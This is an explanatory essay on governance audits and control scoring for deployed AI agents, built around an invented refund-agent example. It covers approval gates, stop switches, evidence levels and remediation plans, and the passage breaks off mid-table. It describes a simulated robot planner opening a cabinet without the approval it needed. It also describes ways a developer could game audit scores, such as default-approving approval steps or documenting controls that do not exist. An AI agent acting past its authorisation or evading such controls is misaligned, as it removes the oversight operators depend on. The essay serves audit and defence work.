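# Do governance audits make deployed AI agents safer? Self-assessment, third-party audit and the evidence on outcomes

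## What a governance audit of an AI agent examines

A governance audit of an AI agent uses evidence to assess the controls around the agent, and the organisation responsible for them, against stated criteria. The agent may answer customers, write software or match invoices. The auditor examines what limits its actions, who supervises it and whether those arrangements work in daily use, and usually provides a score and a list of problems to fix. Some organisations use their own staff for the audit and others hire an outside firm. Outside examination has a longer history in company accounts, food supply and consumer products, and businesses are now applying it to software that acts with little supervision. Writers on the practice disagree about who should do the auditing and how much a good result proves.

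### The agent and its surroundings

An ordinary chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent also takes actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop in which the language model plans a step, the system carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model. In the framework's terms, software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and returns the outcomes, while software called the scaffold connects the model to tools, memory and other services. The harness can also hold an action at a checkpoint until a person approves it, so the agent's autonomy depends largely on where the checkpoints are placed. An *AI agent system* is the model together with the tools, permissions, memory, instructions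 and human approvals through which it takes actions.

The harm an AI agent's mistake can cause depends partly on the tools and controls around the model. For example, an online shop's customer-service agent might handle a complaint about a broken kettle by looking up the order and checking the returns policy. If the agent has no payment tool, misreading the complaint leads to a wrong answer. If it can issue refunds without a limit, the same misreading costs the shop money within seconds, and a customer who discovers which wording triggers it can exploit it repeatedly. If refunds are limited and need an employee's approval, the loss is small or never happens. A test of the model alone would give the same result in all three cases.

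In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) draw a similar boundary. Their audit protocol applies to any system that holds credentials, invokes tools and acts between human reviews. They think a program that scores an application for a person to decide on needs no more than a conventional model audit. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and the refund agent is well within the range that concerns them.

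Older methods of approving software do not transfer easily to AI agents. Conventional automation follows fixed steps, so certifying the program in effect certifies what it will do. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that this is not true of agents, because an agent's behaviour varies with its memory, the other agents around it and inputs that no test suite can list. An auditor therefore has to examine the arrangements that stay in place while the behaviour varies.

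### Controls and control layers

The shop is the *operator*, the organisation that runs an agent in its own business or offers it to customers. The company that built the underlying model is the *developer*. Often a supplier of ready-made agents stands between them. A *control* is a mechanism or procedure whose purpose is to prevent, detect or limit a harmful action, and the shop has five:

- a spending cap: the payment tool rejects any refund above $500;
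- an approval step: a refund above $50 waits until an employee approves it;
- logs: the system records every message, tool call, payment and approval, with the time;
- a stop switch: the duty manager can cut the agent off from the payment tool at once;
- a named owner: one manager answers for what the agent does.

The cap and the approval step are what Reid and colleagues call prevention controls, because they act before any harm occurs. The stop switch is a recovery control, since it limits a failure already under way. Logs do not stop anything by themselves, but the other controls depend on them. A manager who cannot see what the agent has paid out, for example, will not know when to press the switch. Logs also make the audit possible. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied with policy, and attribute responsibility.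 The first two require logs, and a named owner makes the third much easier.

A *control layer* is a group of controls that act at the same level. Telukunta and colleagues distinguish four levels, which are the single agent, agents that interact, people who supervise agents, and the whole fleet in operation. The spending cap belongs to the single agent. If the shop adds a second agent that can issue refunds for delivery complaints, one customer could collect two refunds for one parcel while each agent stays under its cap. This problem arises between the agents, so testing either one alone would not reveal it. At the level of supervision, the auditor would check whether the employees who approve refunds can keep up in the week before Christmas. At fleet level, the auditor would check whether the shop can withdraw a faulty instruction from every running copy of the agent. Assessors often score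 each layer separately, on scales that differ between schemes.

### Risk assessment, audit, assurance and certification

People use these terms loosely. In *What boards should demand from AI*, an article for company directors, Legara puts *risk assessment* first. In this step, the organisation itself works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For the shop, the list might include fraudulent claims, hidden instructions in a customer's message, and an error that repeats the same refund. An auditor can use the list to see which controls matter. For example, an agent that can give away at most $50 needs fewer controls than one that can empty an account.

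*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines an *audit* as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to set the requirements before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

An audit involves two kinds of work, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls verification and evaluation. *Verification* means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a shop's claim that an employee approved every refund above $50. *Evaluation* means measuring or characterising something, such as how often the shop's AI agent refunds goods that the returns policy excludes. The paper calls any activity that includes either one an *assessment*.

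The meaning of "assurance" is less settled. Legara uses it for the formal conclusion of an audit, an opinion that directors, investors and regulators can rely on and that the professional may give at a higher or lower level of confidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it more broadly. They describe an audit as examining outcomes, usually after deployment, and as one part of assurance, which also covers the process, continues throughout the system's life and has a more constructive purpose. Legara's sense is easier to distinguish from the audit itself, since assurance is then the justified confidence that an outsider can draw from the audit work.

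*Certification* is an independent body's formal statement, issued after an audit, that a system or organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC calls the statement a *declaration* when an organisation makes it about itself, and *accreditation* when it concerns the competence of a certifying body. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

### First, second and third parties

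The same vocabulary sorts assessments by who performs them. A *first-party* assessment, or *self-assessment*, comes from the organisation that provides the object or is the object. For the shop, this means its own compliance team, or a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A *second-party* assessment comes from somebody with a user's interest in the object, such as a marketplace that wants to inspect the agent before it lets the shop serve the marketplace's customers. ISO/IEC also lists regulators that enforce consumer protection as second parties, because they represent users' interests. A *third-party* assessment comes from somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

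Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, regardless of who pays. An audit firm may be free of its client's authority and still hope for next year's contract, which is why ISO/IEC defines impartiality, or objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property. Other writers define third parties more loosely. Kim and colleagues include any individuals external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include another department of the same company. Readers told that a "third party" has assessed an agent therefore need to check which definition is being used.

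### A control on paper and a control in use

An auditor can assess the design of the refund approval step, meaning whether it would do its job if everyone followed it. The auditor can also assess its *operating effectiveness*, meaning whether it works in use over a period.

To judge the design, the auditor reads the rule and the configuration behind it. The payment tool may hold back the money until an approval arrives, or the agent's instructions may only tell the model to wait, in which case a single lapse by the model defeats the control. The auditor also checks how the threshold is applied. If the $50 limit applies to each payment rather than each order, the agent can settle a $120 claim in three payments of $40 without any employee seeing it.

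To test operating effectiveness, an auditor needs records from actual use. ENSafrica's *Can Your AI Survive An Audit?* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists what an auditor may reasonably ask about a policy that requires human review of risky outputs: who conducts the review, which outputs they see, whether anyone records it, whether the reviewer can reject an output, and where incidents go. At the shop, the auditor could take three months of refunds above $50 and look for the approval behind each. The payment ledger is a better source for those refunds than the agent's own log, because the log could be missing some.

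The auditor then examines the approvals. An employee who approved six hundred refunds in one afternoon and refused none probably reviewed few of them carefully. A low refusal rate on its own is ambiguous, because the agent may have been right. To test the review, the auditor can add a few plainly unjustified requests to the queue, with the money blocked, and count how many the employee refuses.

A control can fail because busy staff click through a sound rule, or because they carefully apply a badly designed one. An auditor who has read only the documents can vouch only for the control's design.

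### Three objects of audit

The claim that a company has had an AI audit is incomplete unless it specifies what the auditor examined. The auditor may examine a specific agent product, such as a refund agent in the version customers use, along with its tools, permissions and controls. This kind of audit can support a statement such as "the payment tool holds refunds above $50 until an employee approves them".

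An audit can also examine the operator's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines the shop uses to approve, monitor and repair all its agents. For this part, ENSafrica starts with a register of every AI system in use, because employees adopt unvetted tools and suppliers add AI functions to ordinary software. ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems. An auditor might find that the shop has a good procedure for granting new permissions and follows it, without ever testing the refund agent.

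The third is the model developer. Brundage and colleagues consider only this object, proposing audits of the companies that build the most capable models, with deep access to non-public information. They leave aside companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems, because developers control the basic capabilities and behaviour on which everything downstream depends. They also hold that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model or system had also been audited. In the shop's case, the agent's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a customer's message depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which the shop cannot inspect. Its auditor's access to any evidence on this may depend on the contract with the vendor, and ENSafrica warns that traditional audit clauses generally do not cover AI systems.

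An earlier scheme, proposed in *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), divides audits differently, into governance audits of the companies that develop models, model audits before release, and application audits of the products that others build on those models. The paper also considered governance audits of these downstream builders, but set the idea aside as difficult to implement because the builders are so numerous and scattered. An audit of an operator's management system closely resembles a governance audit of a downstream builder.

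A good audit result for one object does not guarantee a good result for another. The shop may have exemplary procedures but a refund agent with the wrong threshold. It may also have a well-guarded agent because one engineer was conscientious, even though the organisation did nothing to ensure it.

### What "effective" has to mean

Kim and colleagues define the effectiveness of an assessment method as the extent to which one can establish a causal relationship between using it and its desired effects, such as diagnosing problems with an AI system. Diagnosis is a reasonable aim for a method, but for someone who relies on audits for safety, an audit is effective only if the auditor finds the fault and reports it truthfully, the operator repairs it, and harm falls as a result.

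An auditor who tests only single payments will not find the split-refund fault, however honest and independent the auditor is. Ghanem and Al-Bander openly acknowledge this limit of their own protocol, which grades independence. They describe the result as "well-attested irrelevance" when a badly designed audit earns a high grade.

An auditor who finds a fault may still report it as minor, or an internal auditor may leave it out because the manager who built the agent also decides on promotions. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team has one probability of seeing a fault and another of reporting it.

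Mökander and colleagues note that an audit report may recommend actions, but the company under audit remains responsible for taking them. At the shop, an engineer has to change the rule so that the threshold applies to each order, and somebody has to test that the change works.

Even then, harm may not decrease. If the agent can also issue store vouchers and the new rule does not cover them, the losses may shift to vouchers. Or the fault may never have cost the shop money, and the losses came from a weakness that nobody examined. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their framework. They rely on the widely accepted premise that good processes shape how a system later behaves, and leave the causal proof to longer studies.

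The steps multiply. In symbols, with each probability conditional on the step before,

P(less harm from this fault) = P(found) × P(reported | found) × P(repaired | reported) × P(harm falls | repaired).

If each of the four steps had a 0.8 chance of success, an invented figure, the product would be about 0.41, so a chain of fairly good steps would deliver a benefit less than half the time. If any one factor is zero, the product is zero, so even excellent detection brings no benefit when nobody acts on the report.

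The prospect of an audit may improve safety before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect independent review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards, and the same could hold for an operator. But the same steps are still needed, now within the company. The shop's own staff must find the split refund, tell someone with the power to change the rule, and see the change through, and the change must then reduce losses.

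An audit that fails at one of these steps may still help the shop win a contract or show a court that it took reasonable care, but neither makes another wrong refund less likely.

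## How control layers are scored and turned into a remediation plan

An audit of the shop's refund agent may find half a dozen faults, and the shop will rarely repair them all at once. Someone has to decide which to repair first and whether the agent may keep paying refunds in the meantime. Several published schemes base both decisions on a score. They differ in what they count and how they combine the counts, so they can put the same agent's repairs in different orders.

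### Four layers and the evidence for each

CASE is a convenient starting point because its whole calculation is public and fits on one line. The name comes from the disciplines that Telukunta and colleagues assign to the four control layers: control theory for the single agent, complex adaptive systems theory for interacting agents, supervisory cybernetics for the people who oversee them, and engineering operations for the fleet. Assessors need little of the theory, but each discipline gives them something to measure.

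The model of control for a single agent is a feedback loop, like a thermostat. The operator states what the agent should achieve, monitoring compares each step with that aim, and a mechanism can bring the agent back on course or stop it. Monitoring cannot trigger a correction if it misses the behaviour where errors build up, so the assessor checks what the monitoring covers as well as whether it exists.

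When agents interact, one failure can set off others. Telukunta and colleagues want *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure sets off, to stay below 1 even under the heaviest load. If *k* is 0.5, one wrong entry in a shared customer record leads to an average of two errors, including the original. At 0.9 the average is ten, and at 1 or more the expected total has no limit.

The test for human supervision is an inequality:

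V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

V(human) is the range of situations staff can handle unaided, V(agents) is the range the agents produce at their busiest, and G is the help staff get from tools that sort, summarise and route cases. If these ranges are read loosely as workload, employees who can properly examine 200 refund requests a day but face 1,000 a day in the week before Christmas need tools that multiply their capacity by five. Telukunta and colleagues concede that such quantities are hard to estimate precisely in a working system.

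At fleet level, the operator sets a target share of correct decisions and derives an *error budget*, the number of wrong decisions it will tolerate. If the shop wants 99.5% of 20,000 monthly refund decisions to be right, the error budget is 100 wrong decisions. As errors use up the month's budget, the agent loses autonomy and more refunds go to employees.

| Layer | What the assessor looks for | Documents that count as evidence |
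|---|---|---|
| Single agent | A stated aim, monitoring with known coverage, a proven way to intervene | Audits of monitoring coverage, test suites, records of intervention drills |
| Interacting agents | A map of which agents affect which, *k* under stress, rules for shared memory | The map itself, stress-test results, the reasons for placing automatic cut-offs where they are |
| Human supervision | Capacity at peak load, severe alerts that go straight to a responsible executive | Capacity calculations, time limits for escalation, training and drill records |
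| Fleet | A single controlled route into production, tested rollback, a live error budget | Deployment settings, error-budget dashboards, rollback and fault-injection records |

### From evidence to a layer score

Each layer has a list of mechanism classes, which are kinds of control such as budget caps or approval gates. There are nine for the single agent, eight for interacting agents, nine for supervision and ten for the fleet. The assessor counts how many the operator can document and how widely they run, then assigns one of five bands:

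- 0.00: no mechanism class has documentary evidence;
- 0.25: at least a quarter of the classes run on some production agents;
- 0.50: at least half run on every agent on a critical path, and the operator measures the coverage;
- 0.75: all of them run across the fleet, with at least yearly drills for those that staff can exercise;
- 1.00: the operator also measures how well the mechanisms work, and renews the certification after every material change.

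Only documents count as evidence, so a capability without a record scores as absent. An interview may help an assessor find a record but cannot replace it. Two assessors score every layer independently and note which classes they counted, so that others can compare the two assessments. If their scores differ by more than one band, they review the evidence together and write down why they chose the final score.

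The shop's approval step, logs and stop switch correspond to three of the nine classes for supervision. If the shop can document them, that layer scores 0.25. The approval step counts even though its $50 limit lets split claims through. Operating effectiveness hardly affects the score until 0.75, which requires drills, and becomes a separate requirement only at 1.00.

Counting also gives every class in a layer equal weight. An approval gate for large payments raises the shop's score as much as having each department supervise its own agents. Below 0.75, an operator can choose which classes to build, and the bands don't prioritise those that would prevent its largest losses.

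### Four ways to combine the layers

Telukunta and colleagues combine the four layer scores into an index:

CASE index = 0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × mean of the four layer scores.

The worked example is an enterprise with strong controls on single agents (0.75), early monitoring of interactions (0.25), moderate supervision (0.50) and a mature fleet operation (0.75). The lowest score is 0.25 and the mean is 0.5625, so the index is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.375. The table compares this scoring rule with three others, first for the enterprise as assessed and then after each of two improvements of the same size.

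| Layer scores | Mean | Minimum | Geometric mean | CASE index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assessed: 0.75, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.515 | 0.375 |
| Single-agent layer raised to 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.553 | 0.40 |
| Interaction layer raised to 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.612 | 0.55 |

Either improvement raises the mean by the same amount. The CASE index rises much more when the interaction layer improves, because that layer's score counts both as the minimum and as a quarter of the mean. A small rise in the weakest layer's score adds 0.7 of its size to the index (0.6 + 0.4/4), while the same rise in any other layer adds 0.1. This difference lasts until the weakest layer's score reaches the next lowest.

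The index determines the maturity level, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The enterprise starts at the level Telukunta and colleagues call "controlled". It stays there if it spends on single agents but rises to "emergence-aware" if it spends on interactions. They conclude that executives should fund the weakest layer first.

They add that when two layers tie for the lowest score, the index moves only if both improve. Their formula contradicts this. After the second improvement in the table, interactions and supervision tie at 0.50. Raising only supervision to 0.75 leaves the minimum at 0.50 but lifts the mean to 0.6875, which raises the index from 0.55 to 0.575. Raising both layers to 0.75 brings the index to 0.75. There is good reason, then, to fund tied layers together, but an operator that can afford only one will still see a small gain.

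Each rule rests on an assumption about whether controls can stand in for one another. A plain mean lets them substitute at a constant rate, so excellent monitoring of each agent makes up for having none between agents. Taking the minimum allows no substitution. This is the most cautious approach, but only improvements to the weakest layer can raise the score. Under the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, substitution gets harder as a layer gets weaker, and a zero in any layer makes the result zero. Telukunta and colleagues keep the geometric mean as a strict check but reject it as the main measure because every operator that lacks the same layer would get the same score.

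High scores in some layers can partly offset a low score in another in the CASE index, although the index is described as "non-compensatory". An operator with perfect scores in three layers and zero in the fourth has a mean of 0.75 and an index of 0.30, which is enough to be classed as "controlled".

Neither extreme is right for every kind of harm. A spending cap built into the payment tool makes up for some inattentive supervision, since it limits the loss whether or not anyone is watching. But if two agents can each refund the same parcel, capping each agent's spending doesn't make up for the lack of a shared refund record. A formula with fixed weights treats both cases alike. Telukunta and colleagues argue for putting heavy weight on the weakest layer because failures in one layer spread to the others. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify choosing a weight of 0.6 over 0.4 or 0.8.

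The weight on the minimum also magnifies disagreement between assessors. Suppose one assessor scores the enterprise's interaction layer at 0.25 and the other scores it at 0.50. They differ by only one band, so they don't have to review the evidence together. But the first score gives an index of 0.375 and the second gives 0.55, which fall in adjacent maturity levels.

### Minimum requirements

A *gate* is a minimum requirement that strength elsewhere cannot offset. An assessor who uses gates withholds a given result until the requirement is met, rather than adjusting an average to penalise weakness. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for robots that has not been peer reviewed, gives an invented example of a robot that delivers meals in a care home. Its weighted mean is a comfortable 857, but it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of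 750. The robot therefore receives only a conditional pass and works under closer supervision until it does better.

The gate that Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, proposes for business agents has no composite behind it. CAGE-1 has twelve dimensions, among them authority, tool safety, human oversight and failure behaviour, and each gets a level from 0 to 4:

- 0, uncontrolled: the control is absent or nobody knows whether it exists;
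- 1, manual: it depends on people remembering to do it;
- 2, defined: the operator has written it down but not consistently automated it;
- 3, enforced: the software imposes it while the agent runs;
- 4, assured: the operator also monitors it, keeps evidence and can replay past decisions.

Every high-risk dimension should score 3 or 4 before an agent goes into production. The requirement depends on what the agent can do, and Sure contrasts an agent that summarises public help pages with a finance agent that can initiate refunds. For the shop, the step from 2 to 3 matters most. An approval rule that exists only in the agent's instructions scores at most 2 ("defined"), while one that the payment tool imposes scores 3 ("enforced"). An average score would let good record-keeping compensate for a rule that the model can ignore, but a minimum score for each high-risk dimension keeps that agent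 out of production.

CAGE-1 contains no fixed list of high-risk dimensions, so the gate's strictness depends on the person who classifies them. With any gate, an agent that narrowly misses the threshold gets the same refusal as one that misses it widely, and an operator just below the threshold has a strong incentive to spend its whole budget on crossing it.

### How good a control is, and how anyone knows

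*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) scores one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as keeping runs within limits or holding consequential actions for approval. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) through basic and adequate to 3 (strong). It also gets a separate *evidence level*, which states how the assessor knows and carries a credit. Without the evidence level, a 2 for an approval step could mean that the assessor tried to bypass it and mostly failed, or that the assessor relied on a favourable description from the supplier.

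| Evidence level | Source | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No assessment was possible | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, after integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 |

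A capability's score is its rating divided by three, multiplied by the credit for its evidence. An adequate approval step scores 2/3 × 0.70, or about 0.47, if the assessor has read it in the configuration, and 0.67 once it has passed testing in the assessor's sandbox. Combining the two numbers partly obscures the difference between how strong a control is and how well it is evidenced. A strong approval step that exists only in a document scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than the adequate one found in the configuration. Naik and colleagues recognise that the score can mislead in this way, and report the ratings and evidence levels beside it.

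The score is a weighted average out of 100, in which a capability counts three times, twice or once according to how much harm a weakness in it could do. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, up to seven. Three gates then limit the result:

- The basics gate holds an agent at zero stripes if nobody can tell what it is for, start it, or understand its tools, or if its published files expose passwords.
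- The safety gate holds it at one stripe if any of six capabilities is less than adequate. They include control of consequential actions, limits on runs, and separation of outside text from instructions.
- The demonstration gate depends on the weakest evidence for the safety behaviours. Documents and code allow at most two stripes, the developer's own runs four, a rerunnable suite or the assessor's sandbox six, and only independent testing all seven.

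Naik and colleagues give the example of an invented agent that scores 51.25, enough for four stripes. It gets only two because nobody has shown any of its safety behaviours in an actual run. They justify the demonstration gate with a case similar to the shop's, in which the approval step is in the code but a setting switches it off in production, and only a run would reveal that.

They also specify what a demonstration must contain. To show that an agent controls its consequential actions, the tester must reach every tool that can take one, include scenarios with hidden instructions that the developer has not seen, and repeat each scenario at least five times with no unapproved actions. A tester who met all these requirements could still miss the split refund if no scenario divided a claim into parts.

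CASE and AgentStripes treat missing information differently. Under CASE, an undocumented control scores zero, the same as a control that does not exist. In AgentStripes, a gate that the assessor could not check leaves the result undetermined, and the report gives a range such as "one to two stripes". AgentStripes also leaves out of the calculation any capability that cannot apply, such as delegation for an agent that works alone. The CASE bands have no entry for a layer that does not apply. Taken literally, they would give an organization with a single agent zero for interactions, and the index would rank that layer first for spending.

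AgentStripes sets its weights, credits and gate thresholds by judgement, and none has yet been calibrated against incidents. The thresholds matter most, because they, not the weights, decided the levels in a first trial on public code.

### Scores from documents and scores from behaviour

An assessor can watch what the system does instead of reading its documents. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated household robots in *EmbodiedGovBench*. They set a task, disturbed it on purpose, recorded every step, and compared the record with a table of what the robot was allowed to do.

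In one example, a robot has to move a mug from the counter to the dining table. The mug is out of sight, and the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open a cabinet and look inside. A planner designed only to complete the task opens the cabinet without approval, finds the mug and delivers it. A planner with a rule-checking filter requests approval, waits 1.2 seconds for it, and also delivers the mug. Both fully complete the task, but the first scores 0.58 on respect for authorisation and the second scores 1.00.

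The full experiment had 125 scenarios and four systems. Three of the systems completed between 88 and 90% of their tasks, but their overall governance scores were only 0.58, 0.64 and 0.72. The system with the filter scored 0.94 and completed about 70%. Some of its lower completion rate is deliberate, since a fifth of the scenarios in each group contained dilemmas, such as two contradictory policies, and the filtered system took the cautious course in these. Qin and colleagues measure correct decisions and recovery as well as violations, because a refund agent that refuses every refund would never break a payment rule.

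Averaging can also hide failures in scores based on measured behaviour. Qin and colleagues say that bad events "should be penalized, not averaged away", but their overall score is an equal-weight mean of four component scores. The weakest system used forbidden capabilities in about a third of its actions in the authorisation scenarios and still scored 0.58 overall, largely because it, like the other three, scored almost 1.0 for recovery. Qin and colleagues attribute the high recovery scores to scenarios that were too easy.

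All four systems ran in simulated rooms, two were simplified imitations of published designs, and Qin and colleagues built the filter and wrote the table of permitted actions themselves. The method, rather than the results, carries over to the refund agent. An assessor who sends the agent a $120 claim and then reads the payment ledger will find the split payments, which counting documented mechanisms cannot reveal. The test covers only the situations the assessor thought to create. Documents can indicate which controls ought to exist in other situations, so a sensible assessment uses them to choose the tests.

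### A remediation plan for the refund agent

The shop can use a score to see roughly where it is weak. To fix those weaknesses, it needs a *remediation plan*, a list of repairs, each with an owner, a deadline and a test for completion. The entries below are invented, but an audit of the shop's agent could plausibly find these faults.

| Finding | Severity | Owner | Deadline and interim measure | Retest |
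|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $50 approval limit applies to each payment, so split claims avoid review | High | Head of payments engineering | 7 days; until then every refund waits for approval | Claim for orders above $50 in two to six parts; no order may receive more than $50 in total without approval |
| Staff approved 17 of 20 unjustified requests that the auditor planted | High | Customer service manager | 30 days; until then a second employee checks refunds above $200 | Plant 20 new requests in a busy week, with the money blocked; staff must refuse at least 18 |
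| The returns agent and the delivery agent can both refund one parcel | Medium | Owner of the delivery agent | 30 days; until then the delivery agent only proposes refunds | Send the same complaint to both agents; the ledger must show one refund |
| Nobody has used the stop switch since launch | Medium | Duty manager | 14 days | Unannounced drill; the agent must lose the payment tool within a minute |

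A finding should describe the fault precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. If it were only "approval controls need strengthening", the engineer wouldn't know what to change and nobody could show that the work was finished. The finding's owner has to be a person with the authority to make the change. The duty manager can run a drill, for example, but someone else would have to own a finding that requires rewriting the payment rule.

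Severity should reflect how much harm a fault can do and how often, so the plan may rank faults differently from the score. Suppose the ledger shows thirty split refunds a week, each paying out $80 that an employee would have refused, and two double refunds a week of $60 each. The split refunds cost $2,400 a week and the double refunds $120. But if the shop has no documented mechanism for interacting agents, that layer scores zero, and the CASE rule of funding the weakest layer first would put the double refunds at the top. That order could still be right, because the ledger records only past losses, and a chain of errors between agents could one day cost far more than $120. The shop should make that argument about its own agents, with a rough estimate, before it follows the index.

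The interim measures matter because the agent keeps running while a fault is being repaired. Sure's scheme ends in a recorded decision to approve the agent, restrict it, repair it, reject it or keep monitoring it. Letting the delivery agent propose refunds but not pay them is one such restriction. Sure also outlines a plan for the first ninety days, in which the operator spends the first month choosing agents and naming owners, the second building evidence and tests, and the third scoring, repairing gaps and issuing the decision. That pace is reasonable for setting up a programme but far too slow for fixing a fault that customers are already exploiting.

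The retest can follow Sure's example of a $75,000 payment to a supplier. Company policy requires an extra approval for payments above $50,000. This payment doesn't have one, so the system must hold it and record why. After someone adds the approval, the tester runs the identical request again, and the payment must go through. Without this second run, an engineer could close the shop's first finding by blocking all refunds above $50, approved or not. The retest should also use amounts and wordings that the engineer has not seen, as Naik and colleagues require for their attack cases, because a patch that recognises three payments of $40 may let four payments of $30 through.

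### Raising the score without lowering the risk

The shop could complete every item on a plan and raise its score without making the agent safer. Under CASE, a control without a record counts as absent, so the easiest improvement is often paperwork. A shop that has been running stop-switch drills for a year will score higher once it writes them up. The record is useful because the next auditor can check it, but it doesn't change the agent or the risk of a wrong refund.

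Naik and colleagues list ways a developer could try to reach a level without serving its purpose: setting a limit on repeated steps so high that no run reaches it, adding an approval step that approves by default, or documenting mechanisms that do not exist. Above two stripes, their demonstration gate should catch these because it requires the behaviour to appear in runs. Below that, a developer could pass some gates with documents alone in the version they tested. They have drafted a stricter rule for the next version.

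Real controls can also miss the harm. The enterprise in the CASE example could raise its interaction layer score from 0.25 to 0.50 with four of the eight mechanism classes. It might choose a map of which agents share data, expiry dates on shared memory, a policy of using different underlying models, and a chart of how far errors spread. Its index would rise from 0.375 to 0.55 and its maturity level by one. But if it ran the shop's two refund agents, both could still refund the same parcel. Replaying real complaints through the two agents together would probably expose the fault. That test is also one of the eight classes, but it adds no more to the score than the map does and takes much more work.

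An operator can also reach the 0.50 band by reclassifying a troublesome agent as non-critical, without changing the agent, because the band covers only agents "on a critical path".

A repair can also reduce losses without raising the score. When the shop's engineer makes the $50 limit apply to each order, this stops the largest known loss but doesn't change the CASE index, because the approval step already counted. In CAGE-1 the faulty limit could even have been rated level 4, since software can enforce, monitor, record and replay a badly written rule as reliably as a good one. A manager whose bonus depends on the score would have little reason to put that repair first. The plan can partly correct for this by including a measure that isn't in the score, such as dollars refunded in violation of the returns policy per thousand orders. The shop should calculate it from the payment ledger before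 the repairs begin and again a few months after they end.

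## The case for self-assessment

Most of the people who would carry out a remediation plan already work for the operator. The argument for having them do the assessment too is that they can see everything, assess every agent, repeat the check cheaply after each change, and fix what they find.

### What insiders can see, and how often they can look

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a second scheme by the same author as CAGE-1, describes a customer-support agent that receives a complaint, searches company policy, opens a case and sends a reply to an employee for review. The agent may find a policy that the company has since replaced, rely on a stored memory that a different team wrote, or use a tool with wider permissions than the employee has. In each case, the model may have followed its instructions exactly. To recognise the fault, an assessor has to know which policy is current, who wrote the memory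 and what the employee may do. Staff know these things or can ask a colleague, but an outsider has to request the information and can only request what they know exists.

Insiders can also cover more agents. An outside audit examines the systems named in its contract, whereas Sure's plan for a new programme devotes the first thirty days to an inventory of every AI system and agent, each with an owner. The number of agents is probably growing quickly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites KPMG figures that put the share of organisations deploying agents at about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI, published the figures itself. There seems to be no comparable figure for how many operators assess the agents they deploy. Academic work is little help here, since Raji and Bashir reviewed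 21 peer-reviewed papers on agent governance and labelled only one as empirical.

The argument from repetition is the strongest, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an assessor checks the agent at intervals of length T, and each check has a probability p of finding a fault that is there. A fault that appears at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next check, and every miss adds another T. The average time until someone finds it is therefore

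T × (1/p − 1/2).

A perfect outside audit once a year (T = 12 months, p = 1) finds a fault after six months on average. A monthly internal check that catches a fault only half the time (T = 1, p = 0.5) finds it after an average of a month and a half. If the fault is the split refund, at $2,400 a week, the shop loses about $62,400 with the annual audit and $15,600 with the monthly check. Staff would need to catch only about 15% of faults at each monthly check to match the annual audit's average delay.

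The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the shop's staff miss the split refund because nobody thinks to test a claim split into several parts, they will miss it every month, and p is effectively zero for that fault. Frequent self-assessment works well for faults that staff overlook by accident, but poorly for those they are not equipped to find or would rather not report.

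Staff may also speak more freely when nobody outside the organisation will read their answers. An engineer who suspects that customers can get around the approval limit can say so internally without telling customers how to do it. If the same engineer can change the payment rule, they can fix the fault without first reporting it to an auditor, waiting for management to reply or arguing about wording. But this candour depends on what managers do with the answers. If an honest "no" would delay a launch, the engineer has a reason to write "partial" even on a confidential form.

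### Two questionnaires in use

Self-assessment usually means filling in a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drafted a maturity model with 22 questions in March 2026. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler for its clients, explains a framework for American financial firms that combines a self-assessment questionnaire with 230 control objectives. The questionnaire helps a firm work out what level of control to expect, given how far it has deployed AI.

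AGL-1 has just seven questions. The user answers each from 0 to 3: 0 if the control is not visible, 1 if it is documented but manual, 2 if selected systems have it, and 3 if it is a reusable control for the whole enterprise. For each question, Sure describes a weak and a strong sign to help the user choose. The shop's answers below are invented.

| Area | What the user has to answer | The shop's situation | Score |
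|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Do we know which agents, models and tools exist? | A manager updates a spreadsheet by hand | 1 |
| Identity | Can we restrict access by user, agent, role and purpose? | The returns agent can open only the current customer's orders; the delivery agent can open all of them | 2 |
| Policy | Does software enforce the rules while the agent runs? | The payment tool enforces the approval limit for returns only | 2 |
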